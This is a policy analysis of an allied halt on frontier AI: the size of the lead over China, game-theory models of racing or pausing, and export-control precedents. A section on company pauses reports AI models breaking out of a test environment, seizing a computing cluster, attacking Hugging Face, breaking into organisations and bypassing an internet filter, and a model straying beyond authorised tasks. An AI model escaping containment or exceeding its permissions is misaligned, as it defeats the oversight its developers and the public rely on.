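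Superintelligence may still be some way off when the rival catches up with the members' best model. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching it takes another 24 months of progress at the frontier pace. The rival then builds it (L + 24)/r months after the halt, where L is the members' lead in months and r is the rival's pace as a fraction of full pace. With a four-month lead, that is 28 months at full pace and 56 at half pace. Halving the rival's pace therefore delays superintelligence by 28 months, while extending the lead from four months to 18 delays it by only 14 at full pace, because the slower pace applies to all the progress the rival still has to make.

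### How large the lead is

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. These comparisons are a rough guide to China's position, because the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch combines many tests into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the older model, rather than plausibly match it. Epoch had previously found an average lag of three months for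 January 2023 to October 2025.

The true gap is probably wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading American companies also hold back some of their best models, so Epoch AI cannot score them.

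The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. These results don't measure how far behind the same models are in other areas, such as AI research, and AISI warns against reading them that way.

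Other estimates concern China directly. MIRI's 2025 estimate of six months is for how long China would take to catch up, so it already includes an assumption about the pace of development. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. IFP, an American think tank that favours preparing for a slowdown but not a halt, puts the gap at about eight months. It expects Chinese organisations to have a model by the end of 2026 that is as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April of that year.

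Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months as a policy goal, but it estimates that the present lead is "at least several months". IFP thinks the lead could pass two years in the best case. IFP expects much tighter chip controls to add several months, and it cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from copying American models would add about seven more.

A lead of four to eight months is therefore a reasonable assumption for a halt that began now. To start with a lead of 18 months, the founders would have to pass the new controls and then keep developing AI until the gap had grown. They would move closer to superintelligence to gain time before someone else built it. In the invented example above, 14 more months of frontier work would use up more than half of the remaining 24 months and lengthen the lead by only 14.

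### What sets the rival's pace

On Epoch AI's general measure, open-weight developers have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier, so they have been advancing about as fast as the leaders (r in the formula has been close to 1). But they did this with the leaders' help, and a halt would end some of that help.

Distillation (training on another model's outputs) would continue at first, because members' companies would still be selling access to their best models. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. According to IFP, this lets them skip much of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for which American companies use a great deal of compute. Chinese developers also use American models to assist their own research. Both practices could continue until the rival caught up. The pace might even exceed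 1 for a while, since the model being copied would no longer be improving.

After that, the rival would have nothing better to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be about twice as wide without such help, which suggests that losing it would slow the rival a lot.

A single value of r is therefore too simple. Suppose the rival closes an eight-month lead at full pace, then covers the remaining 24 months of progress at half pace. It catches up after eight months and reaches superintelligence after 56. Anyone watching only the first eight months would conclude that the halt had failed to slow it down.

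Theft could cut the lead, L, to zero overnight. IFP says that well-resourced, state-backed hackers can already steal a model's weights (its trained parameters) and that AI companies cannot stop them. A thief would have an exact copy of the members' best model, whereas distillation only approximates it. If the stolen model were good at AI research, r would also rise, because the thief could use it to develop the next one. A halt gives members more time to protect their model, which is no longer changing, and thieves more time to steal it.

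A shortage of chips also makes copying less effective. IFP argues that the smaller a Chinese model is compared with the American one it learns from, the less it gains from distillation, and a company short of chips has to keep its models small. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have only about ten times as much to use, because China can buy, smuggle or rent much of what it cannot make. Closing those routes would lower r, although better algorithms would gradually raise it again.

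The rival's intentions also matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, Chinese companies might match the members' existing products quickly and then put less effort into going further. A measure of r based on chatbots and hacking tests would not show this drop in effort until the rival had caught up.

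### Whether holding back can serve a state's own interest

Critics of a halt usually say that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Two papers dispute this with game theory models in which two states each choose to race or hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, begin by accepting what advocates of a race believe. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that these beliefs make racing extremely dangerous:

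- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished.
- A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control.
- The few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own democracy.

Each state would therefore prefer that neither built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Economists call this a trust dilemma, because a state wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

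A country does not need to be very confident that its rival will hold back to do so itself. If the chance that the rival will hold back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could survive imperfect inspections.

The result depends heavily on valuing joint restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were worth less than 2, racing would always be better. Racing is also always better for the government in the earlier example, which values being the only builder at 4 and a full halt at 2.5. Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove their starting assumptions, so their argument should trouble someone who wants to race for military dominance more than someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic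 gains.

In a trust dilemma, if an allied coalition visibly stops first, its rival gets a payoff of 10 for joining and only 2 for continuing. A government that would rather be the only one building AI would still be tempted to continue.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system, but a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. A government concerned only with its survival accepts the 10% risk. If the coalition could push the chance of China building it below 10%, that government would hold back. A government's confidence that a rival has stopped, or has been stopped, can matter more than any change in its view of superintelligence.

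*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a more detailed model with a leader and a laggard. A state that wins the race safely gets 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (coming second is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If either state loses control, both get −C, so C = 1 means a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good.

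Roussel and colleagues, drawing on surveys of AI researchers, give a state that races a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses has no such risk, but it is less likely to win against a rival that races. How much less likely depends on σ, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take. When σ is low, a small advantage almost decides the race.

Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With s = 0.85 for the safety of racing and B = (1 − s)/σ, the conditions for pausing are:

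- if the rival pauses, C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1
- if the rival races, C ≥ qsW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, which Roussel and colleagues use for moderately well-informed enemies, the formulas give these thresholds:

| State | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader with a 75% chance of winning | None: it always pauses | 0.58 |
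| Laggard with a 25% chance | 1.64 | 3.75 |

Two equal rivals both race if C is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, as in a trust dilemma. If σ falls to 0.1, the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because a burst of speed is then much more likely to decide the race.

The unequal pair resembles an allied coalition facing China. If C is between 0.58 and 1.64, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. At C = 1, for example, the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 25% to 41%. The leader accepts this because pausing is worth 0.52 to it on average, compared with 0.49 for racing. Above 1.64, the laggard pauses too. So the more cautious state can rationally pause first, and whether its rival follows depends on how much that rival fears a catastrophe.

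This result supports an allied-first halt less than it seems to, because a pause in this model is much milder than a halt. A coalition that had halted would be building nothing, but a state that pauses can still win, as the leader in the last example does 59% of the time. Whatever it then builds is perfectly safe.

The answer changes if a halted state has no chance of winning and its rival is certain to finish. Racing is then better by 0.85 × W × P, where P is the state's chance of winning if both race. For the leader above, this comes to 0.64. The severity of a catastrophe, C, doesn't affect this result. The risk of catastrophe in the model is 15% whichever racing state wins, so stopping doesn't reduce it.

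A long halt can still make sense for reasons not included in the model. The rival might join the halt, fail, or progress so slowly that researchers learn how to control superintelligence first. Two states racing each other might also take more than a 15% risk, or a government might think it is more likely than its rival to lose control. Most of these reasons depend on having enough time, and so on L/r and the coalition's power to slow or persuade the rival.

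Roussel and colleagues also list as simplifications that each state chooses once, acts as a single decision-maker and puts the same value on C. They expect that adding more states would leave less room for pausing. They cite polls, open letters and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, but most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and none of it shows what Beijing thinks C is. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors, including Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

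### What happened when companies paused

AI companies have faced a smaller version of the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (a small L, in the terms used above), according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

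Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work that summer after their own models misbehaved. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, they broke out of a closed test environment and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, according to IFP. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet.

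Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal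 safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, that same week.

These episodes show that a frontier developer can stop important work within days and accept some commercial loss, but they are weak evidence that anyone would hold back for years. The summer pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to continue. The companies were also fixing faults in their own systems, which they would have had reason to do even without competitors.

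Anthropic's February change more closely resembles a coalition's problem, since the company was weighing restraint against its rivals' progress. But no authority can impose the same rule on every government, as a government can on the companies in its country. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies seem to have reached this conclusion. According to IFP, they asked the US government in July to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible.

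A coalition of states could also restrict an outsider's access to chips and tax its sales, while OpenAI could do neither to Google during a pause. But a company can reverse a pause quickly. Governments that have written a halt into law and dispersed their research teams would find it much harder to start again, which makes their promise more believable but also makes a mistake more damaging.

### Making the time last

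Members could start by making their best models harder to copy. They could stop publishing the weights of advanced models, since nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. They could also verify the identity of foreign customers and limit what users outside the coalition can do with the strongest models. Companies would need to share information about suspicious accounts, and IFP wants American authorities to confirm that this would not break competition law. These measures would reduce sales, and perhaps goodwill in countries the coalition hoped to recruit.

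Protecting models from theft would cost far less than developing them. IFP cites estimates from RAND, an American research organisation, that a small data centre secure enough to resist the most capable state hackers would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. Ideally, members would secure their models before halting, because a single theft could erase their lead.

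A halt would also free a lot of computing power. Leading AI companies now use more of it to develop their next models than to serve customers, according to IFP. Members could use some of it to make existing AI cheaper, which would reduce the economic cost of holding back, and some to learn how to control more capable systems. They could also use existing models to find and repair weaknesses in important software. That would protect them from a rival's better hacking tools, though probably not from a superintelligence.

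### When members should reconsider

Members could estimate r by testing the rival's new models against their own older ones. Suppose they halt with an eight-month lead and test the rival's latest model three months later. If it matches the members' best model from five months before the halt, the rival is still moving at full pace. If it matches their best model from six and a half months before the halt, the rival is moving at half pace.

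Today's tests are too imprecise to tell these cases apart with confidence. One of AISI's two kinds of hacking test put a model four months behind, and the other put the same model almost seven months behind. That gap between the results is bigger than the difference members would be looking for. Members would need better private tests, or more time than a short lead allows.

Some developments would call for a new decision even without a precise figure:

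| Sign | Effect on the formula | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The rival catches up faster than planned on several private tests | r is higher than members assumed | Tighten controls on chips and access to models |
| Someone steals a leading model | L falls to about zero | Plan as if the rival has already drawn level |
| The rival automates most of its AI research | r could rise sharply | Seek an urgent agreement, with stronger penalties ready |
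| Large new data centres appear that nobody can inspect | r could rise once they open | Step up intelligence work and sanction suppliers |
| The rival stops releasing its best models | Members can no longer measure L or r | Assume a smaller lead |

The last sign may already be appearing. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open-weight releases and keeping their best models private.

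Members would also need to decide early whether to resume. If restarting frontier work took three months and their lead was due to run out after eight, they would have to decide by the end of the fifth month. Keeping teams and computing clusters ready would shorten the restart but make other countries doubt that the halt was real.

If a rival is catching up, members of the same coalition might disagree about whether to resume development. A government that thinks nobody could control superintelligence gains nothing by building it first, so it should spend the remaining time on pressure and negotiation. A government that trusts its own engineers and mainly fears Chinese dominance would want to resume while it was still ahead.

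## Whether the allies would stay together

Allies might quarrel over more than whether to resume development. They agree more about China than about AI, and each would give up something different in a halt.

### What each member would give up

The United States would lose the most from a halt. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, while it was still privately held, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Much of that valuation presumably depends on better future models, which a halt would forbid. Anthropic and its rivals could still sell their existing models, but with nothing new to offer they would increasingly compete on price.

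Countries that supply the chip industry would stop selling to outsiders, and would probably sell less to members too, since members' AI companies would no longer need chips to develop more powerful models. ASML sold about €10 billion of machines and services to China in 2024, or 36% of its revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) puts the current share at nearly 30%. Tokyo Electron got more than 40% of its sales from China in the year to March 2024.

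Taiwan's position is different because TSMC sells mostly to American companies, so the halt itself would hurt the company more than the embargo on China. TSMC takes in about $165 billion a year, according to Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Many Taiwanese also see their chip factories as a reason for other countries to defend the island, and a halt would make those factories less important.

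The Gulf states hope data centres will replace some of their oil income. The United Arab Emirates has secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and Saudi Arabia has a comparable arrangement, according to Bauerle Danzman. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the Emirates could use one year's delivery to complete about 17 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Under a halt, these chips could still run existing models, but inspectors would monitor them, and there might be too few customers for the planned data centres.

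Most other allies would mainly lose the better AI they would otherwise have bought. That loss would be small at first, so they may worry more about Chinese retaliation. About 25% of Australia's exports go to China, according to Berliner Zeitung's *China und Australien*. After Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China restricted imports of Australian wine, barley and coal, and it lifted the last of those restrictions only at the end of 2024.

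A halt might still seem fairer to the allies than today's export controls. The Dutch and Japanese now give up sales to China while American AI companies keep growing. Under a halt, the American companies would give up the most.

### Open and hidden defection

A member can break a halt without leaving it.

| Form of defection | Example | Who might be tempted | When others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
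| Open withdrawal | A new president announces that the country is leaving | The United States, which has least to fear from the others | Immediately |
| Weak enforcement | Officials approve a suspicious export without checking it | Countries that export chips and machines | Often years later |
| Secret work | A defence ministry trains a model above the limit at a hidden site | Countries with skilled developers and strong intelligence services | Perhaps never |
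| Hosting work abroad | A data centre rents chips to a developer from outside the coalition | Countries with many chips and few developers | When inspectors check its customers |

Open withdrawal does the most political damage, but the other members can respond to it. Members may find hidden defection more attractive. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that continues while the others pause could take the lead.

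Enforcement can be weak even if no government decides to cheat. A licensing office with too few staff will let through exports it should block, and the coalition's leader, the United States, could have this problem. Bauerle Danzman reports that key staff have left the US Bureau of Industry and Security or moved to other jobs.

Small risks add up over a long halt. Suppose the halt depends on six members (the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Emirates), and each has a 5% chance of defecting in any year. The chance that all six stay for five years is 21%. If the yearly chance of defecting is 1% instead, the chance that all six stay rises to 74%. This calculation treats the risks as independent, but one departure would probably encourage others.

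### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952. CoCom had no treaty, no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each government licensed its own companies' exports. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could request an exception, which any other member could veto.

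CoCom lasted until 1994, so allies can restrain their trade together for more than four decades, though imperfectly. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States itself asked for more exceptions than any other member.

The worst known breach began in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut metal along nine axes at once, which let the shipyard make smoother, quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials it was exporting simpler two-axis equipment, and they approved the sale.

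The first machines arrived around the end of 1982. Three years later Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom about it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They acted only in 1987, after the United States had produced more evidence.

A Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of the contract's value, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The political consequences were much greater. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and American members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban both companies' products.

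American businesses that relied on Toshiba parts then lobbied against the ban, and Congress passed a narrower law in 1988. For three years it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and it stopped federal agencies from buying from their parent companies, with exceptions.

The scandal did improve enforcement. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new export-control law in December 1987. The next month, CoCom's members agreed to shorten their export-control lists and enforce them more strictly.

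How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, because its submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. For a halt, Japan's slow response is more worrying than the damage. Japan responded more than four years after the first delivery. During a similar delay in a halt, better algorithms could let a developer manage with far fewer chips.

### How the Dutch and Japanese joined the chip controls

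The United States announced its October 2022 chip controls without matching rules from the Netherlands or Japan. Under American pressure, the Dutch had withheld a licence to export ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. But ASML could still sell China its immersion machines, an older kind that prints through a film of water and can make fairly advanced chips if the factory repeats the process several times.

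| Date | Step | Months after the American rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The three governments reach an understanding but publish no text | 4 |
| July 2023 | Japan begins to control 23 types of equipment | 9 |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands begins to control ASML's newer immersion machines | 11 |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adds two older immersion models | 23 |
| April 2025 | The Netherlands expands its controls again | 30 |

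The Dutch and Japanese governments shared some of the United States' security concerns, but they were also under American pressure. The United States claims authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, so it could try to block sales even if the two governments allowed them. When it extended that authority in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had their own controls. Japan's rules do not name China, which made them somewhat easier to defend to the Chinese government.

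Chinese factories used the delay to buy machines. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, although some of the increase came from older orders. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced an advanced phone processor for Huawei, apparently with immersion machines it already owned. The controls still did not cover less advanced machines, and ASML could keep servicing many of the machines it had sold. South Korea, which makes some chipmaking equipment and has large memory factories in China, did not adopt matching rules at the time.

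Bringing two friendly governments into controls on one industry took nine to 11 months, longer than the four to eight months by which the United States probably leads China in AI. If the coalition's founders halted first and negotiated the controls afterwards, they could lose their lead before the controls took effect.

China can also pressure one ally at a time. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of simple chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control of the company.

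### Pax Silica

The United States already leads an AI coalition, though its purpose is very different from a halt. Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) describes it as an effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to Asia Times, Taiwan came to the launch as a guest, and the Netherlands and the Emirates attended without signing. The Netherlands and the Emirates joined later, and by November 2026 there were 26 signatories.

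Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who created Pax Silica, wants an "insurmountable" competitive edge over adversaries. When 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI's opportunities in June, Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

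On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, were not among them.

The signatories agree that they should protect two things together. One is sensitive technology, including the knowledge and equipment needed to produce it, which they want to keep from thieves and hostile buyers. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also plan working groups, and the five proposed so far would cover:

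- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure hubs for supplies
- the security and resilience of AI

The Pax Silica declaration protects supply chains and does not restrain AI. It does not limit training, provide for inspections or set penalties. Two of the five groups would encourage countries to develop or use more AI. The declaration is also non-binding, as The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* point out. A halt agreement could reuse its definition of sensitive technology and its contacts between export-control officials, but the members joined to get more AI and would have to agree to a halt instead.

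Some of them also want to stay on good terms with China. Within a week of the declaration, Australia and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI safety, regulation and use, though Berliner Zeitung notes that the agreement doesn't include developing AI together. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, talked to Chinese leaders about using AI in health care and manufacturing. On the same visit, his government agreed to negotiate an upgrade to its trade agreement with China, according to *APEC events set stage for continued bilateral engagements* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation.

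None of this breaks the declaration, and the United States talks to China about AI too. A dialogue on safety might help a coalition persuade China to join. Wong's interest in practical cooperation is harder to reconcile with a halt, because members would have to exclude Chinese AI products if China stayed out.

### Whether allies could trust the United States

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company therefore shut off both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details. Mondaq's *AI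 Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Close allies got no special treatment. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access with everyone else. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and that Washington gave it "zero chance". The prime minister's spokesman denied any such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. Diplomats told Reuters that leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

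Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

The episode is somewhat encouraging about enforcement, since the US government got a frontier model switched off worldwide within hours. But access to existing models would be one of the main benefits of membership under a halt, and allies now know that Washington can withdraw it overnight without explanation.

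The European Commission said the order was further evidence that Europe needed more technological independence. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how to achieve it. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint European effort like the one that created Airbus, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Fable. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. His approach would suit a halt better, because Kutyniok's would create more frontier developers to stop.

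American chip policy has been no steadier. Since the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, each country has had to negotiate for its own chips. The rule had favoured South Korea, among others, but according to Bauerle Danzman the country now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and the H200 licences followed.

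Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or Japanese would keep giving up Chinese customers for a policy that Washington itself is undermining. She adds that in March 2026 Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain after it refused to let American forces use shared bases for strikes on Iran. An ally could reasonably fear that a future president would use its access to chips or AI as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

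The allies might stay in the coalition anyway, because they have no good substitute for American chips and models. An executive at Cohere, the Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments plan to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't". This dependence would help hold allies to a halt that Washington wanted, but it would also make it hard for them to continue the halt if Washington abandoned it.

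### Ways to keep members in

Sharing the cost of the halt would help members whose losses are mainly commercial. ASML keeps about half its revenue after production costs, so losing €10 billion a year in sales to China would reduce its annual profit by roughly €5 billion. That is a large loss for one company, but a group of rich governments could cover it with a small tax on existing AI services. Compensation would do less to satisfy an American government that wanted superintelligence for military power.

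Members could also share computing power that the halt had freed. This would be a stronger reason to stay than a single payment, since a country that left would lose its supply. But if most of the chips were in the United States, the US government could cut off the other members, as it did in June. Spreading the chips among several members would reduce that danger, but would give more governments chips they could seize and use if they left.

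Joint decisions would protect members against sudden changes. CoCom let any member block an exception, which made it hard for one government to weaken the rules openly. A coalition of ten could require eight votes to raise the limit on training or approve a sale of chipmaking machines to an outsider. It could let the United States suspend a member's access to AI in an emergency, with the suspension ending after two weeks unless most members confirmed it. The US government would have to let foreign governments vote on what American companies may sell, which it has rarely done.

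A delay before withdrawal gives the other members time to react. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and claimed ten years later that it had only one day left. If restarting frontier work takes three months, a three-month delay gives the other members no head start, while the 12-month delay in the MIRI draft would give them a head start of nine months.

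The waiting period for withdrawal has to come with physical measures. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement and could not formally do so until November 2020, but the wait did not make the Trump administration cut emissions. A country leaving a halt could use the time to hire researchers and prepare data centres. Inspectors would need to stay until the chips were removed or disabled.

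Automatic penalties are meant to deal with members' reluctance to punish a friend. Suppose a government gains $1 billion by allowing a forbidden sale, and the others have a 25% chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $4 billion for the sale to lose money on average. Members could deposit that much in advance, in accounts spread across the coalition, so that nobody would have to collect it from an unwilling government.

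The European Union's experience with budget rules suggests that large members will escape such penalties. In 2003 France and Germany, both over the deficit limit, persuaded other governments to suspend the procedure against them. The EU later made penalties harder to block, but in 2016 it set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero.

The halt would be hardest to sustain if the United States left, because it has the strongest models and designs most of the chips. American presidents have often withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could pass a similar law for a halt, though no court has yet ruled on the NATO law.

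## Whether pressure speeds up rivals' programmes

Critics of the American chip controls argue that the controls have pushed China into making what it used to buy. If the critics are right, a coalition that cut China off to protect a halt could face a stronger rival a few years later, even if the allies stayed together.

The criticism that pressure speeds up a rival's programme often mixes the claims that the rival spends more, that it produces more, and that it reaches the frontier sooner than it would have under open trade. A country can spend and produce far more than before and still reach the frontier later, because much of the effort goes into replacing things it could have bought. Chips and AI models also have separate frontiers, so export controls could speed up China's chipmakers while slowing down its AI developers.

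### China was already spending

China's main state fund for the chip industry, nicknamed the Big Fund, has raised money three times.

| Round | Size | American pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 139 billion yuan | No broad campaign against Chinese chipmaking |
| October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | A three-month ban on sales to ZTE in 2018, and the blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019 |
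| May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | The controls of October 2022 and their extension in 2023 |

The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have come to about 300 billion yuan. The October 2022 controls could account for the remaining 44 billion yuan or so ($6 billion). This estimate is crude because earlier pressure on ZTE and Huawei probably enlarged the second round too, and the fund is only part of what China spends on chips. Still, China would clearly have spent heavily without the 2022 controls.

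Self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a Chinese goal since at least 2015, when the Made in China 2025 industrial plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. China Focus dates the goal later, to 2020, and argues that the controls cemented it.

The plan lacked customers. Factories in China made only about 16% of the chips the country used in 2020, according to the market-research firm IC Insights, because buyers preferred better foreign chips. The controls then cut off many of those foreign chips. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that in September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said China could not let others decide whether it got chips and had to aim for complete self-sufficiency. A guaranteed market may have helped Huawei more than any state fund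 did.

Beijing has since protected that market itself. After the United States banned sales in April 2025 of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, the Chinese government pushed companies towards domestic chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In July 2026 it told leading AI companies they could apply to buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng, in *Game-changer?* (2026), that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

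### Output has grown, but from a low base

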